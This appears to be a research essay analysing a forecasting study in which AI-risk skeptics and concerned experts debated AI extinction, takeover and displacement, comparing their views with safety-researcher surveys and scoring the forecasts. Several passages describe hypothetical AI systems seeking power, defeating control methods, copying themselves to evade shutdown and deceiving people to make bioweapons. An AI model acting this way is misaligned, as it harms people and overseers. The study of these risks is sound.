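FRI listed 11 outcomes, worded so that only one could come true, and told participants to assume that nothing other than AI would wipe out humanity. Most involve "powerful AI", meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. More than 60% of a panel of American economists would have to agree that AI had reached this level. FRI measured well-being by how people rate their own lives from 0 to 10, using the median country's average. For 2020 to 2022, that country was Bolivia, at 5.7.

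| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| People deliberately use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect | 3% | 0.01% |
| AI, or people using it, cut the population by more than half | 5% | 1% |
| Well-being below 4, mainly because people misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
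| Well-being below 4, mainly because of AI that nobody directed to do harm | 1% | 2.5% |
| Well-being between 4 and 8 | 10% | 25.5% |
| Well-being above 8 | 38% | 13.5% |
| People develop powerful AI but don't deploy it widely | 4% | 20.4% |
| Nobody develops powerful AI | 12% | 10% |
| Something else | 4% | 1% |

(FRI took the median of each row separately, so the columns don't add up to 100%. It also had to discard one skeptic's answers to four of the questions because of a mistake in its own wording.)

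Both groups thought powerful AI was very likely this century. Rosenberg and colleagues report medians of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group, apparently calculated by subtracting the figures for "nobody develops powerful AI" from 100%. The groups disagreed far more about what such AI would do. Before rounding, the concerned group's median for AI intentionally causing extinction was 800 times the skeptics'. Their median for people using AI to cause extinction was 18 times the skeptics', so the dispute is mostly about what AI would do without a human intending extinction.

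The concerned group also gave almost three times as high a probability to the best outcome, a world with well-being above 8. The skeptics gave more weight to futures in which life goes on much as it does now, or in which people build powerful AI but make little use of it. They also gave higher probabilities to widespread misery without mass death, for example under a global surveillance state. If AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies, there is less reason to expect either extinction or very high well-being.

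### Why the skeptics expected a delay until 2450

FRI asked participants in what year, if ever, they would expect to agree that AI had displaced humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future". This would require AI to be at least as dominant over humans as humans were over other animals and plants in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics.

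Some concerned participants must have thought displacement could go well, because the group's median participant expected it by 2045 but gave only a 35% chance of any of the survey's bad outcomes before 2100. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether the question about displacement covered people who defer to trustworthy AI advisers, or who gradually turn themselves into artificial minds. The reader would have preferred to ask when AI will be as far ahead of people as people are ahead of field mice. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that their wording may not match people's intuitions about which futures are bad.

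The skeptics' answers still put about 350 years between AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically useful thinking and AI that runs the world. To find out why, FRI read the skeptics' written reasons and held follow-up calls with three of them.

One reason the skeptics gave was that AI could beat people in 95% of fields and still depend on them for important tasks in the rest. They compared this to self-driving cars, where many rare, difficult situations had slowed progress. They also cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often master abstract reasoning before they can move and perceive as well as a small child. Without capable robots, they thought, AI would struggle to gain control of physical resources. Two skeptics expected limited gains from training on more text and said they would change their view if AI could learn from sensory data as humans do.

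Others stressed how slowly people adopt new technology. Blake noted that old tools survive because people are attached to them and because they are still more useful than forecasters assume. In the closing survey, two concerned participants, Quentin and Zoe, listed the difficulty of integrating AI into the economy among the skeptics' best arguments. People might also decide against using powerful AI, or find it too expensive. The skeptics' median forecast for this was 20.4%, five times the concerned group's.

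These obstacles could plausibly account for decades of delay, but 350 years is harder to explain. Part of the reason may be that the question asks for the year in which someone would expect to agree, which is roughly when their probability passes 50%. Suppose a skeptic gives displacement a 45% chance by 2150 and adds one percentage point every 60 years after that. This person will answer 2450, even though they think that if displacement happens by then, there is a 90% chance it happens by 2150. Three skeptics answered "never", so doubt about whether AI will ever displace people probably made the median later too. Rosenberg and colleagues call their own explanation of the gap preliminary.

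The skeptics described several futures in which AI becomes very capable and humanity survives:

- AI remains a tool, with effects on the world similar to those of the internet.
- AI pursues goals of its own, but people or other AI systems keep it under control, or it shares human values.
- People and AI gradually merge.
- AI brings about a major collapse through war, mass death or economic disaster, and humanity recovers and either controls AI or stops developing it.

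The merger fits awkwardly into FRI's definitions. Under the rules for the main question, it would not count as an existential catastrophe if all humans chose to become digital entities, even though biological humans would no longer exist.

### Would explosive growth be a good sign?

If AI transforms the world within decades, the effect should show up in economic growth. FRI asked whether world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in any year by 2070. A rebound from a recession would not count, because output is compared with its previous peak.

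The concerned group's median was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%. The concerned forecasts ran from 15% to 75% and the skeptics' from 0.1% to 11.2%, so the ranges didn't overlap. The skeptics' low figure is compatible with their 90% forecast for powerful AI by 2100 if that AI arrives late in the century or companies are slow to adopt it. But it means they thought AI was very unlikely to transform the economy in the next few decades.

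Participants disagreed just as much about what such growth would mean, even within both groups. Ten of the 22 would be more worried about existential catastrophe if it happened, eight would be less worried, and four wouldn't change their forecasts. Among the concerned participants, five would be more worried and six less. Among the skeptics, five would be more worried, two less, and four wouldn't change their forecasts.

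Two concerned participants, Vincent and Stella, show how far apart people in the same group could be.

| | Vincent | Stella |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of growth above 15% | 35% | 52% |
| Risk now (calculated from the other rows) | 30% | 10% |
| Risk if it happens | 60% | 1% |
| Risk if it doesn't | 13.9% | 19.8% |

Vincent thought that economically useful AI and AI capable of ending the world would have a lot in common, so explosive growth would be a sign of danger. Stella noticed that FRI's rules excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so growth above 15% would mean that people had learned to control very capable systems. For a catastrophe to follow, a later system would have to defeat the control methods that had worked until then, and the earlier systems would have to be unable to help devise better methods. Stella would be more worried than Vincent if the growth never came.

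This rule about control may explain some of the split, since other participants may have overlooked it or given it less weight. The skeptics were divided too, though the answer mattered less to each of them than to any concerned participant. Ash would go from 0.1% to 0.5% if the growth happened, while Dean would drop from 1% to 0.7%. Flint saw no clear link, because extinction would depend on whether AI was badly misaligned.

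Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people who debate whether AI will cause explosive growth should spend more time on what such growth would imply for risk. The forecasts support this, because convincing every participant that the growth was coming would make about half of them more worried and more than a third less worried.

### How much the groups agree about the next thousand years

FRI grouped the six bad outcomes at the top of the first table, from deliberate extinction to low well-being, and asked when one of them might occur.

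| Period | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The last row comes from a separate answer, the probability that none of these outcomes would occur, which had medians of 60% and 70%. The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to 39.6%, well above their total of 30%. Medians can do this even if every individual is consistent. Suppose three people divide their probabilities among the periods like this:

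| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 10% | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| Person B | 10% | 0% | 20% | 30% |
| Person C | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 20% | 30% |

The medians for the periods add up to 40%, but the median of the individual totals is 30%, because a different person gives the low answer in each period.

In the forum discussion, Pascal, a concerned participant, guessed that his own side saw this century as unusually dangerous and that the skeptics expected the risk to stay fairly constant for the next few centuries. The survey results largely match his guess. The skeptics' medians imply a risk of about ten percentage points per century until 2100 and 12 in the century after that. The implied risk then falls to about 2.4 points per century, so the skeptics also seem to expect a dangerous period, but a longer one. The concerned group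 thought that if humanity got through this century, it would probably be safe from AI for the next nine.

Rosenberg and colleagues describe these results as substantial evidence that the groups disagree less over longer periods and about a wider range of harms. In percentage points, however, only the longer period brings the groups closer together. On existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was 167 times the skeptics', a gap of about 20 percentage points. Counting lesser harms in the same period cuts the ratio to 4.6 but widens the gap to 27 points. Also extending the period to a thousand years cuts the ratio to 1.3 and the gap to ten points.

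The two groups also differed in which disasters they thought most likely. In the first table, the three kinds of extinction make up about two thirds of the concerned group's probability for bad outcomes by 2100, and less than 1% of the skeptics'. (These shares are rough because they come from adding medians.) Most of the skeptics' probability was for misery or the loss of half the population. FRI didn't ask about extinction alone after 2100, so we can't tell from the survey whether the skeptics thought AI would eventually kill everyone. Blake mentioned a 4% forecast of extinction by 2200 on another forecasting platform, but didn't say whether that meant extinction from AI.

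Even the similar totals are weak evidence of a shared view. At least three quarters of the concerned group gave a bad outcome a higher probability than the median skeptic did. Nobody has a track record of forecasting events centuries away. Gus, a skeptic, considered such long-term forecasts very unreliable, and Stella described her own as a back-of-the-envelope estimate. People who know almost nothing about the year 2800 may well settle on something like 30% or 40%, whatever they think about AI.

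Summaries can lose these qualifications. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), a newsletter promoting the interview with Karger, gives the skeptics' 30% as the chance of "catastrophic AI outcomes" over a thousand years. It lists the figure among the tournament's results, next to forecasts from dozens of superforecasters and AI experts, but the figure comes from the adversarial collaboration, where it was the median forecast of 11 people.

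The skeptics' comments on their own low forecasts are better evidence of agreement. One called the risk "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes". Blake thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". With eight billion people alive, those probabilities correspond to 48 million and 1.2 billion expected deaths, and either would justify a great deal of safety research and testing.

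For more drastic measures, though, the difference could matter. Stopping AI development for ten years would delay any medical and economic benefits, and someone could reasonably think this worthwhile if the risk is 25% but not if it is 1%. Timing matters too, because people who expect most of the danger after 2100 can wait to see how AI develops, while those who expect AI to displace humans by 2045 have much less time.

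## Participants' arguments: which disagreements safety researchers seldom have among themselves

Much of the two groups' disagreement was not specific to AI. Rosenberg and colleagues report that both sides accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while concerned participants thought it was the claim that this species would go on surviving alongside something smarter than itself. Karger told 80,000 Hours that he had found significant evidence that such differences in worldview, and different long-run expectations, help explain the gap between the groups.

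AI safety researchers, meaning people who study how to make advanced AI safe or how to govern it, may seldom meet a skeptic's starting assumptions at work. But a question that divides them from outsiders can also divide them from one another, so a disagreement is absent from their field only if the field's own surveys and debates show little dispute over it. Severin Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that even experts in the wider AI profession often greet research on catastrophic risks with skepticism.

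### What the field's own surveys show

In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, ac and jonasschuett (2021) collected answers from 75 of the 135 safety and governance researchers they approached. People in the field have run similar surveys since.

| Date | Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 75 safety and governance researchers | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% | 23% |
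| May 2021 | 44 people working on long-term AI risk | A drastically worse future because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended | 30% | about 40% |
| February 2026 | 59 leaders and thinkers on existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment of humanity before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |

The questions differ too much to show a trend, but the answers varied widely. In 2021 one respondent answered 2% and another 96%, and in 2026 the answers ran from 5% to 95%. In percentage points, the most and least worried people in the field are much further from each other than the least worried are from the skeptics. But even the lowest answer in 2026 was about 40 times the skeptic group's median of 0.12%. This is partly because the 2026 question covered more outcomes. Also, few people who think the danger is negligible would be invited to such a gathering or agree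 to come.

A wide range of totals also doesn't reveal which premises people dispute. Two researchers could say 5% and 95% because they disagree about a single technical problem, while both take for granted everything the skeptics doubted. It is therefore necessary to go through the disagreements one at a time. (FRI gave the skeptics aliases beginning with A to K and the concerned participants aliases beginning with P to Z.)

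### How fast the world can change

The skeptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly. Kim applied this to the fear that AI will speed up its own development. Books made it easier to write and print more books, trucks carried parts for other trucks, and computer chips helped engineers design better chips, yet none of these technologies set off runaway growth. Suppose each round of improvement makes possible another round *r* times as large. If *r* stays at 0.5, the gains add up to only twice the first one, but if it stays at 1 or above, they grow without limit. Kim argued that one can't tell from feedback alone which case applies.

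Kim also doubted that a shortage of researchers was slowing AI companies down. Google could afford many more researchers and chose not to hire them, so AI that matched a human researcher in skill and cost might not speed up progress. Dean added that data centres take years to build and that chip factories could not quickly make even five times as many processors.

Xander replied that AI workers would differ from earlier inventions because they could invent things themselves. For most of history, more resources supported more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources. Xander argued that this loop weakened in the 1960s, when population growth stopped following economic growth. AI could restore it, and companies can build data centres much faster than parents can raise children. Xander also thought it would be faster and cheaper to run more copies of a model than to find and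 train good researchers.

The concerned group drew on a different piece of history: when humans arrived on most continents, many of the large mammals died out, and other human species disappeared too. On a call with Blake, Wesley asked what would happen if aliens landed who were far more intelligent than people and needed a different atmosphere. If Blake would still expect humanity to survive because it always had, they disagreed about how resilient people are, but if Blake would be terrified, they disagreed about whether AI resembles the aliens.

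Blake thought that both AI's arrival and its ability to kill everyone could take longer than Wesley expected. Blake compared forecasting extinction by 2100 to predicting that a car would crash between mile 1 and mile 1.1 of a road, and found it suspicious that the dangerous period matched the lifetimes of people now alive. The moderator suggested that Blake was reserving most of the probability for developments nobody had thought of. Wesley then asked why nearly all of those developments should leave humans alive.

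Humanity has survived many surprises, which is some reason to expect it to survive more. But since other human species disappeared, none of those surprises has involved a rival of similar or greater intelligence. The extinction of large mammals is not a close analogy for AI either, because the mammals did not design humans and could not test them before they arrived.

Safety researchers do argue about how abrupt the transition to powerful AI will be. In conversations published in 2021 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety research group, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a more abrupt transition than Paul Christiano did. Christiano had defined a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by 19% a year. The skeptics thought growth above 15%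 in any year by 2070 very unlikely, so most of them didn't expect even the slow takeoff that Christiano had in mind.

The pattern is similar for dates. Everyone in the 2026 survey expected at least an even chance that by 2045 AI would be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. In a much larger 2023 survey of AI researchers, the middle half of answers for full automation ranged from about 2045 to beyond 2120. Full automation is a harder target, and AI improved a great deal between the two surveys, but these probably don't explain the whole difference. Safety researchers debate whether change will be fast or extremely fast, but seldom whether it will be slow, so disagreement about slow change largely meets the test for being missing.

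### Arguments that nobody has tested

Skeptics gave little weight to arguments that depend on several steps of theory. Gus distrusted thought experiments because he had spent so much time on them at college. Blake listed fears that had once sounded well reasoned, including the population explosion, Halley's Comet and the Y2K computer bug. These examples are weaker than they look. Programmers spent years repairing software before 2000, so the mild outcome doesn't show that the danger was imaginary. The failure of past predictions of human extinction is also weak evidence, because nobody would be alive to consider them if one had come true.

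Wesley denied that the case for worry was long or convoluted. In Wesley's summary, people are trying to build something that could kill everyone if it wanted to, they seem to be getting closer, and they don't know how to control what it will want. The last of these claims covers most of what the groups disputed. Stella, another concerned participant, gave perhaps the clearest statement of the skeptics' complaint. Stella wrote that many arguments about AI risk combine vague concepts such as "intelligence" with long reasoning that lacks direct evidence, and that such arguments are often wrong.

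Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued about why the groups differed in their trust of theoretical arguments. One suggested that the concerned group might not especially favor theory. AI has never caused a catastrophe of this kind, so a skeptic can point to the historical record, while anyone who expects a break with that record has to explain why it will happen. Another reader agreed but said this didn't make long arguments more reliable, and that positions that are hard to argue for are usually false. The same reader asked whether the concerned group trusted such arguments on other subjects or only on AI, which could be special pleading. FRI has said it would like to find out, and to learn whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast better or worse than others.

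The most technical exchange was about whether instrumental convergence would lead AI systems to seek power. Eve posted an essay by Andrei Plakhov, an AI technical lead at the Russian company Yandex. He considers the familiar story of an AI that turns the world into paper clips because each extra clip earns it more reward. Plakhov thinks a real engineer would ask for many clips within a limited time and budget, with almost no credit for making more. Engineers routinely use such methods, called regularisation, to keep solutions simple. The system might still steal, evade taxes or ignore safety rules, and people might die, but it would gain nothing from taking over the planet.

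Wesley answered that machine-learning researchers who worry about AI mostly don't believe the paper clip story. They expect an advanced AI to understand what people want, but fear that it won't care. Wesley also cited a paper by Alexander Turner in which power-seeking is common even among systems with bounded goals. Eve objected that the paper didn't show such a system going as far as killing everyone to make one more clip. Wesley thought that sufficiently powerful systems could arrive at killing everyone by the same reasoning that leads weaker ones to steal or evade taxes.

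Each had found a gap in the other's case. A system whose goal is exactly a thousand clips may still have a reason to stop people from interfering, because doing so makes it more likely to reach that goal. Whether it would go to extremes depends on how its designers penalise cost and side effects, and on whether training gives it the goal they intended. Plakhov's argument assumes that training does, but Stella argued that an AI might learn to imitate people without acquiring their values, just as a person can predict an animal's behaviour without thinking like the animal.

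Other skeptics thought that dangerous goals were possible but rare. Gus put the chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction at 15%. Blake pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their kitchens without trying to find every cockroach on earth. Dean and Ash argued that deception and violence have drawbacks for whoever uses them, and another skeptic expected systems trained on human data to absorb human values. The concerned group replied that an AI could harm people without disliking them, because it might want the energy and materials they use, or see them as a threat while it was still weak enough to be stopped.

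Safety researchers have argued about the value of theory for years, but they rarely give it so little weight that they put the risk at one in a thousand. In the MIRI conversations, Richard Ngo pressed Yudkowsky for successful predictions that would justify trusting his abstract account of how intelligent systems pursue goals. Attendees at the 2026 gathering were still divided on how well alignment was going. Some thought researchers had greatly reduced the worrying behaviour in trained models, while others thought the models were misaligned enough to be an existential danger if they became more capable.

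### Counting the steps to extinction or survival

Three skeptics named the number of steps to extinction as their main disagreement with the other side. Teshi, a concerned participant, explained how the two groups' reasoning differed. A skeptic lists the events that must all happen for humanity to die out and multiplies their probabilities. If there are four such events and each has a 30% chance given the ones before it, the probability of extinction is

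0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.8%

Teshi called this "default-success", because people survive unless the whole chain happens. Teshi and many others in the concerned group reasoned from "default-failure", and listed what must go right. Perhaps researchers must find a way to make AI safe, every leading developer must use it, and governments must stop anyone who won't. If each of these has an 80% chance given the others, the probability of survival is

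0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%

and the probability of extinction is 49%. All seven of the individual estimates might sound reasonable, but the two results can't both be right. The first list may leave out other routes to extinction, and the second may leave out other ways to survive. People also tend to judge each step separately when they should be assuming that all the earlier ones have happened. If an AI has already defeated its developers' controls, for example, it is more likely to defeat the next set.

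Safety researchers know this problem well. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. They were that advanced AI agents become feasible, that people have strong incentives to build them, that safe ones are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones, that some seek power in harmful ways, that this grows until humanity loses control, and that the result is an existential catastrophe. He multiplied his estimates:

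0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

He later raised the total to more than 10%. Yudkowsky has long criticised estimates of this form because, in his view, people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages and giving each a moderate probability. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, has argued that many different routes lead to disaster and that humanity must avoid all of them.

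One skeptic in the collaboration worked through Carlsmith's questions and got about a hundredth of their own forecast, which was then 0.2%. The result, roughly 0.002%, is 2,500 times lower than Carlsmith's original total. If the gap is spread evenly over six steps, the skeptic's probability is lower by a factor of only 3.7 at each step. The skeptic didn't fully trust the result and lowered their forecast only to 0.1%, partly because they were uncertain about such distant events and disliked forecasting close to zero.

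People in the field clearly do disagree about this. Dividing the problem into steps didn't settle the disagreement, because modest differences about each step combined into an enormous difference in the answer.

### Whether AI could kill everyone

Several skeptics could imagine AI killing billions of people but not the last few million. Ike thought that a full nuclear war would probably kill 60% of humanity and was unlikely to kill 99.99%. He noted that about three quarters of people in Papua New Guinea live by subsistence in rural areas, and that their survival alone would leave more than 7 million people. Claire gave the example of Iqaluit, a northern Canadian town reachable only by air or sea. Even a virus that killed 99.9% of a population of eight billion would leave eight million, well above the one-million threshold in FRI's definition of collapse.

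Kim also argued that a very powerful AI would have little to fear from people and so little need to exterminate them, while a weaker one might need to but would be more likely to fail. Pascal thought that an AI able to kill 60% of humanity would be smart enough to wait until it could be certain of killing everyone. This answers Kim only if the AI can safely wait and still wants people dead once it is that powerful.

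Pascal broadly accepted the skeptics' account of how hard extinction would be, but asked Flint whether it would matter if an AI could do it with less than 0.1% of its resources. Flint said it would. Pascal then calculated that if AI made the world economy grow by 15% a year for 30 years, output would become 66 times as large, and at 30% a year about 2,600 times as large. Pascal thought an AI was unlikely to cause extinction with so small a share of its resources in the slower case without radical new technology, but fairly likely to in the faster one. Their disagreement had shifted from logistics to economic growth, though neither had given up their position.

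Others in the concerned group thought that AI would need much less. Vincent imagined a system that was superhuman only at breaking into computers. It could copy itself, acquire more computing power, and make a biological weapon by using automated laboratories or deceiving people. Ume added that a superintelligence would think of methods people couldn't. That could be true, but nobody can test it in advance, and a skeptic could equally say that people will think of defences nobody has imagined yet.

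The skeptics' median forecast for the death of more than 60% of humanity was about eight times their median for existential catastrophe, compared with 1.6 times in the concerned group. But individual skeptics differed. Hank thought the lesser disaster was four or five times as likely as extinction, while Dean put the lesser disaster at 2.1% and extinction at 1.5%.

Safety researchers disagree about this too. Ryan Greenblatt estimates that an AI takeover would kill about half of all people and carry about a 25% chance of human extinction. In 2026 one respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humanity would permanently lose power.

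When AI safety researchers debate extinction, they mostly ask whether an AI that had taken control would choose to kill everyone. They give less attention to the practical obstacles that the skeptics found so important, such as reaching people in remote places like Iqaluit. They have less reason to study these obstacles because many of them would already regard the loss of control as a catastrophe.

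### Guardrails, warnings and competition

James compared society to an immune system. If an AI did something bad by 2030, that would show worse was possible, but people would also react by making AI safer, so James wouldn't raise a forecast just because an AI had caused harm. Kim had become more confident that governments would regulate AI after seeing how they responded to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Blake thought people had a far stronger collective instinct for self-preservation than the concerned group believed.

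Riley, on the other side, noted that the world had come close to nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, that nuclear weapons had spread despite efforts to stop them, and that governments had responded badly to climate change. Regulation usually arrives years after the first problems. Companies also have an incentive to take risks that everyone else would find unacceptable. A company might think a new system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 20% chance of making the company very rich. It would keep most of the profit, but the whole world would bear the risk. If ten companies each took an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be almost 10%.

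James also described a "warning paradox". His forecast was low partly because safety researchers were worried enough to work hard to prevent a disaster, and theirs might be high partly because people like him were not worried. Both could therefore be partly right about a danger that is large unless people work to prevent it. A low forecast would then depend on some people continuing to act as if the risk were high.

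The skeptics thought it much less likely than the concerned group did that by 2030 the United States would require tests before deployment, so their confidence in society was not simply confidence in early regulation. They seem to have expected ordinary engineering caution at first, then a strong response once danger became visible. Some skeptics named society's response as the main disagreement, while no concerned participant named policy.

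In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rodriguez took the thousand-year forecasts to mean that the skeptics weren't confident things would go well and just expected trouble to take longer. That reading fits the forecasts, but it omits what several skeptics wrote about counting on safeguards. James thought that experts underrated the value of safeguards that were very good but imperfect.

Researchers on AI governance argue about these questions all the time. The 2021 survey also asked how likely it was that too little technical safety research would make the future drastically worse. One respondent answered 20%, but gave 90% on the question about AI not doing what its deployers intended, reasoning that solving the problem would take much more than technical work. Another thought people had so little interest in safety that they might ignore a solution. A third expected that a civilisation willing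 to pause and do the research properly would remove most of the danger.

By 2026 attendees broadly agreed that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough without stronger oversight. They could still disagree about plenty, including which rules would work and whether governments would adopt them in time. But few people in the field seem to hold James's view that society will probably manage the problem.

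### Choosing whom to believe

Members of each group expected to learn more when their own peers changed their minds than when the other side did. Blake blamed the concerned group's confidence on "silos that lack ideological diversity", in which people worked through disaster scenarios based on theories that probably would not match reality. Wesley thought the superforecasters' usual method was less suitable for this subject because different comparisons with the past gave different starting probabilities, so forecasters needed to discuss how AI works.

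The reader who distrusted long arguments also said, in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, that an argument probably isn't good enough if it fails to persuade intelligent people chosen for their record of accurate prediction. The reader added that safety researchers have a strong personal reason to believe their own conclusion, because it would make them some of the most important people in history, while the superforecasters would have lost little by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%.

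This is a fair challenge, but the superforecasters' record is mostly on short-run questions, and they have a reputation for caution to protect. The reader's comparison with philosophy is more persuasive. Philosophers often come across arguments with plausible premises that convince almost nobody except the people who made them, and they learn not to trust such arguments too much. People on LessWrong also try to follow arguments wherever they lead, but they more often end up agreeing with each other. This may be because their arguments are better, or because they were similar people to begin with.

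Surveys of safety researchers can't show whether the field is right to trust its own members, because the organisers choose whom to ask. The debates about the surveys are more helpful. After the 2026 survey results appeared, one reader complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them essays by leading advocates of those ideas, and then reported their opinions as the view of the field's leaders. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays, and that the attendees' views varied widely. Another reader listed several schools of thought that such a gathering could miss, from academic machine learning to the campaign for a pause in AI development.

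People in the field object when they think one circle is speaking for everyone, but they argue much less about whether generalist forecasters' views should count for as much as specialists'. This disagreement and the one over the speed of change are the two that the collaboration brought out most clearly and the field discusses least.

### Agreement and division inside the two groups

McCluskey admitted that he had largely forgotten about intelligent people who thought AI was overhyped, which is direct evidence of a narrow conversation, though from only one person. The organiser of the 2021 survey also underestimated the range of opinion in the field, even though he worked in it. He had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would see more than a 10% chance that a failure to solve technical safety problems would permanently and drastically reduce the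 value of the future. On a similar question, only 11 of the 19 technical and strategy researchers from those organisations did, so more of his colleagues had doubts than he expected.

The concerned group also agreed strongly about how some events would affect their level of concern. According to an appendix by Rosenberg and colleagues, everyone in the group who answered would have moved in the same direction on eight questions. (Their main text counts nine, and the appendix seems to have some labels swapped, since it shows all seven people becoming less worried after a war between major powers.) The skeptics did not all agree in this way on any question, mostly because some of them always said the event would make no difference.

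This is weaker evidence of groupthink than it may seem, because only a handful of people answered some of the questions, and nearly anyone worried about alignment would be reassured by a solution to it. It is more interesting that all 11 concerned experts would have been less worried if the United States adopted several of the proposed AI regulations, even though a government might do so only because AI had become frightening. Six skeptics would also have been less worried, and the other five said their level of concern would not have changed.

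The concerned group was divided on other questions. A finding that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown would have alarmed eight of them and reassured three. They split almost evenly on explosive economic growth. Their opening forecasts ran from 4% to 65%, about a 45-fold difference in odds. Stella suggested that if progress were smooth, many AI systems with different interests might keep one another in check and preserve existing institutions, which is close to an argument several skeptics made.

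By the same measure, the skeptics were far more divided. Their final forecasts ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, about a 20,000-fold difference in odds. Skeptics at both ends of that range would have told a policymaker that catastrophe was unlikely, but they had less in common than the group's name implies.

None of this can show how diverse opinion in the field is. FRI selected the concerned participants because they were worried about AI risk, so a safety researcher who put the risk at 1% would not have qualified for that group. Some people also wrote much more than others, and Blake alone supplied a large share of the skeptics' published arguments. If nobody in the concerned group made a certain point, it may be worth looking for elsewhere in the field, but its absence isn't evidence that nobody there makes it.

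The skeptics also had premises that they seldom had to defend to one another. Gus described extinction from AI as a risk from sentient machines and doubted that larger models would become sentient. Flint also thought the danger required "super-sentient" AI. But most of the concerned group's argument doesn't depend on sentience, because a system could plan, deceive people and resist being switched off without having any experiences.

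Blake assumed that very intelligent beings tend to have broad and interesting aims, and doubted that a superintelligence would rampage around the universe collecting resources. A moderator replied that exploring the universe or creating beauty would also take energy, and that an AI could destroy humanity while pursuing aims far richer than making paper clips. Blake answered that an AI might need only a quiet place and a few solar panels to do mathematics forever. Some AIs might be like this, but the skeptics' low forecasts depend on nearly every powerful AI needing that little, or on people stopping the ones that need more.

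## Scored predictions: how both sides have done since 2022

Many of the skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, but AI has not followed that pattern since 2022. AI systems scored higher on several tests than either group in the tournament expected, and the superforecasters underestimated the scores by more than the experts did. Across all the subjects FRI has scored, though, the two groups were about equally accurate.

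### The first 38 questions to resolve

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters had almost the same accuracy as experts answering questions in their own fields.

FRI measured differences in accuracy in standard deviations, which describe how much scores vary between people. If scores follow a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above average did better than about 84% of people.

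| Comparison | Difference in standard deviations | Equivalent move from the 50th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate group of participants against the least accurate | 0.18 | Up to the 57th |
| Educated members of the public against the median participant | −1.82 | Down to the 3rd |
| Median of participants' forecasts against individual participants | About 1 | Up to the 84th |

The difference between superforecasters' and experts' scores was not statistically significant, so neither a strong general forecasting record nor specialist knowledge gave a visible advantage in these three years. The public scored much worse, which shows that skill or effort did improve scores and that the other two groups' similar results did not come from guessing.

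However, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. FRI explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. This gives some support to the skeptics' habit of starting from the past. But a rule that predicts no change gives zero probability to anything unprecedented, so it will score perfectly on human extinction every year until extinction happens.

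Taking the median of many forecasts helped because people's errors partly cancel. If three people predict 2, 5 and 9 for something that turns out to be 6, they miss by an average of 2.7, but their median misses by only 1. FRI found weak evidence that the median forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change, but they were not more accurate than extending the existing trend. A median can't correct an error that nearly everyone makes in the same direction, and participants made two such errors, one about AI and one about climate technology.

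### Four AI results that surprised both groups

Three of the AI questions were about benchmarks, standard sets of test problems. MATH contains problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, about ten years before the superforecasters' median date. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

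| Outcome reached | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress on all four questions, and the experts came closer each time. How strongly the results favour the experts depends on whether the four are independent. If they were, multiplying the probabilities would show that the superforecasters gave the whole set about one chance in 32,000 and the experts about one in 500, which favours the experts by a factor of 65. But all four depend heavily on how fast large language models improved after 2022, and someone who misjudged that would probably have missed every one. If the four are closer to a single result, the factor is only about three.

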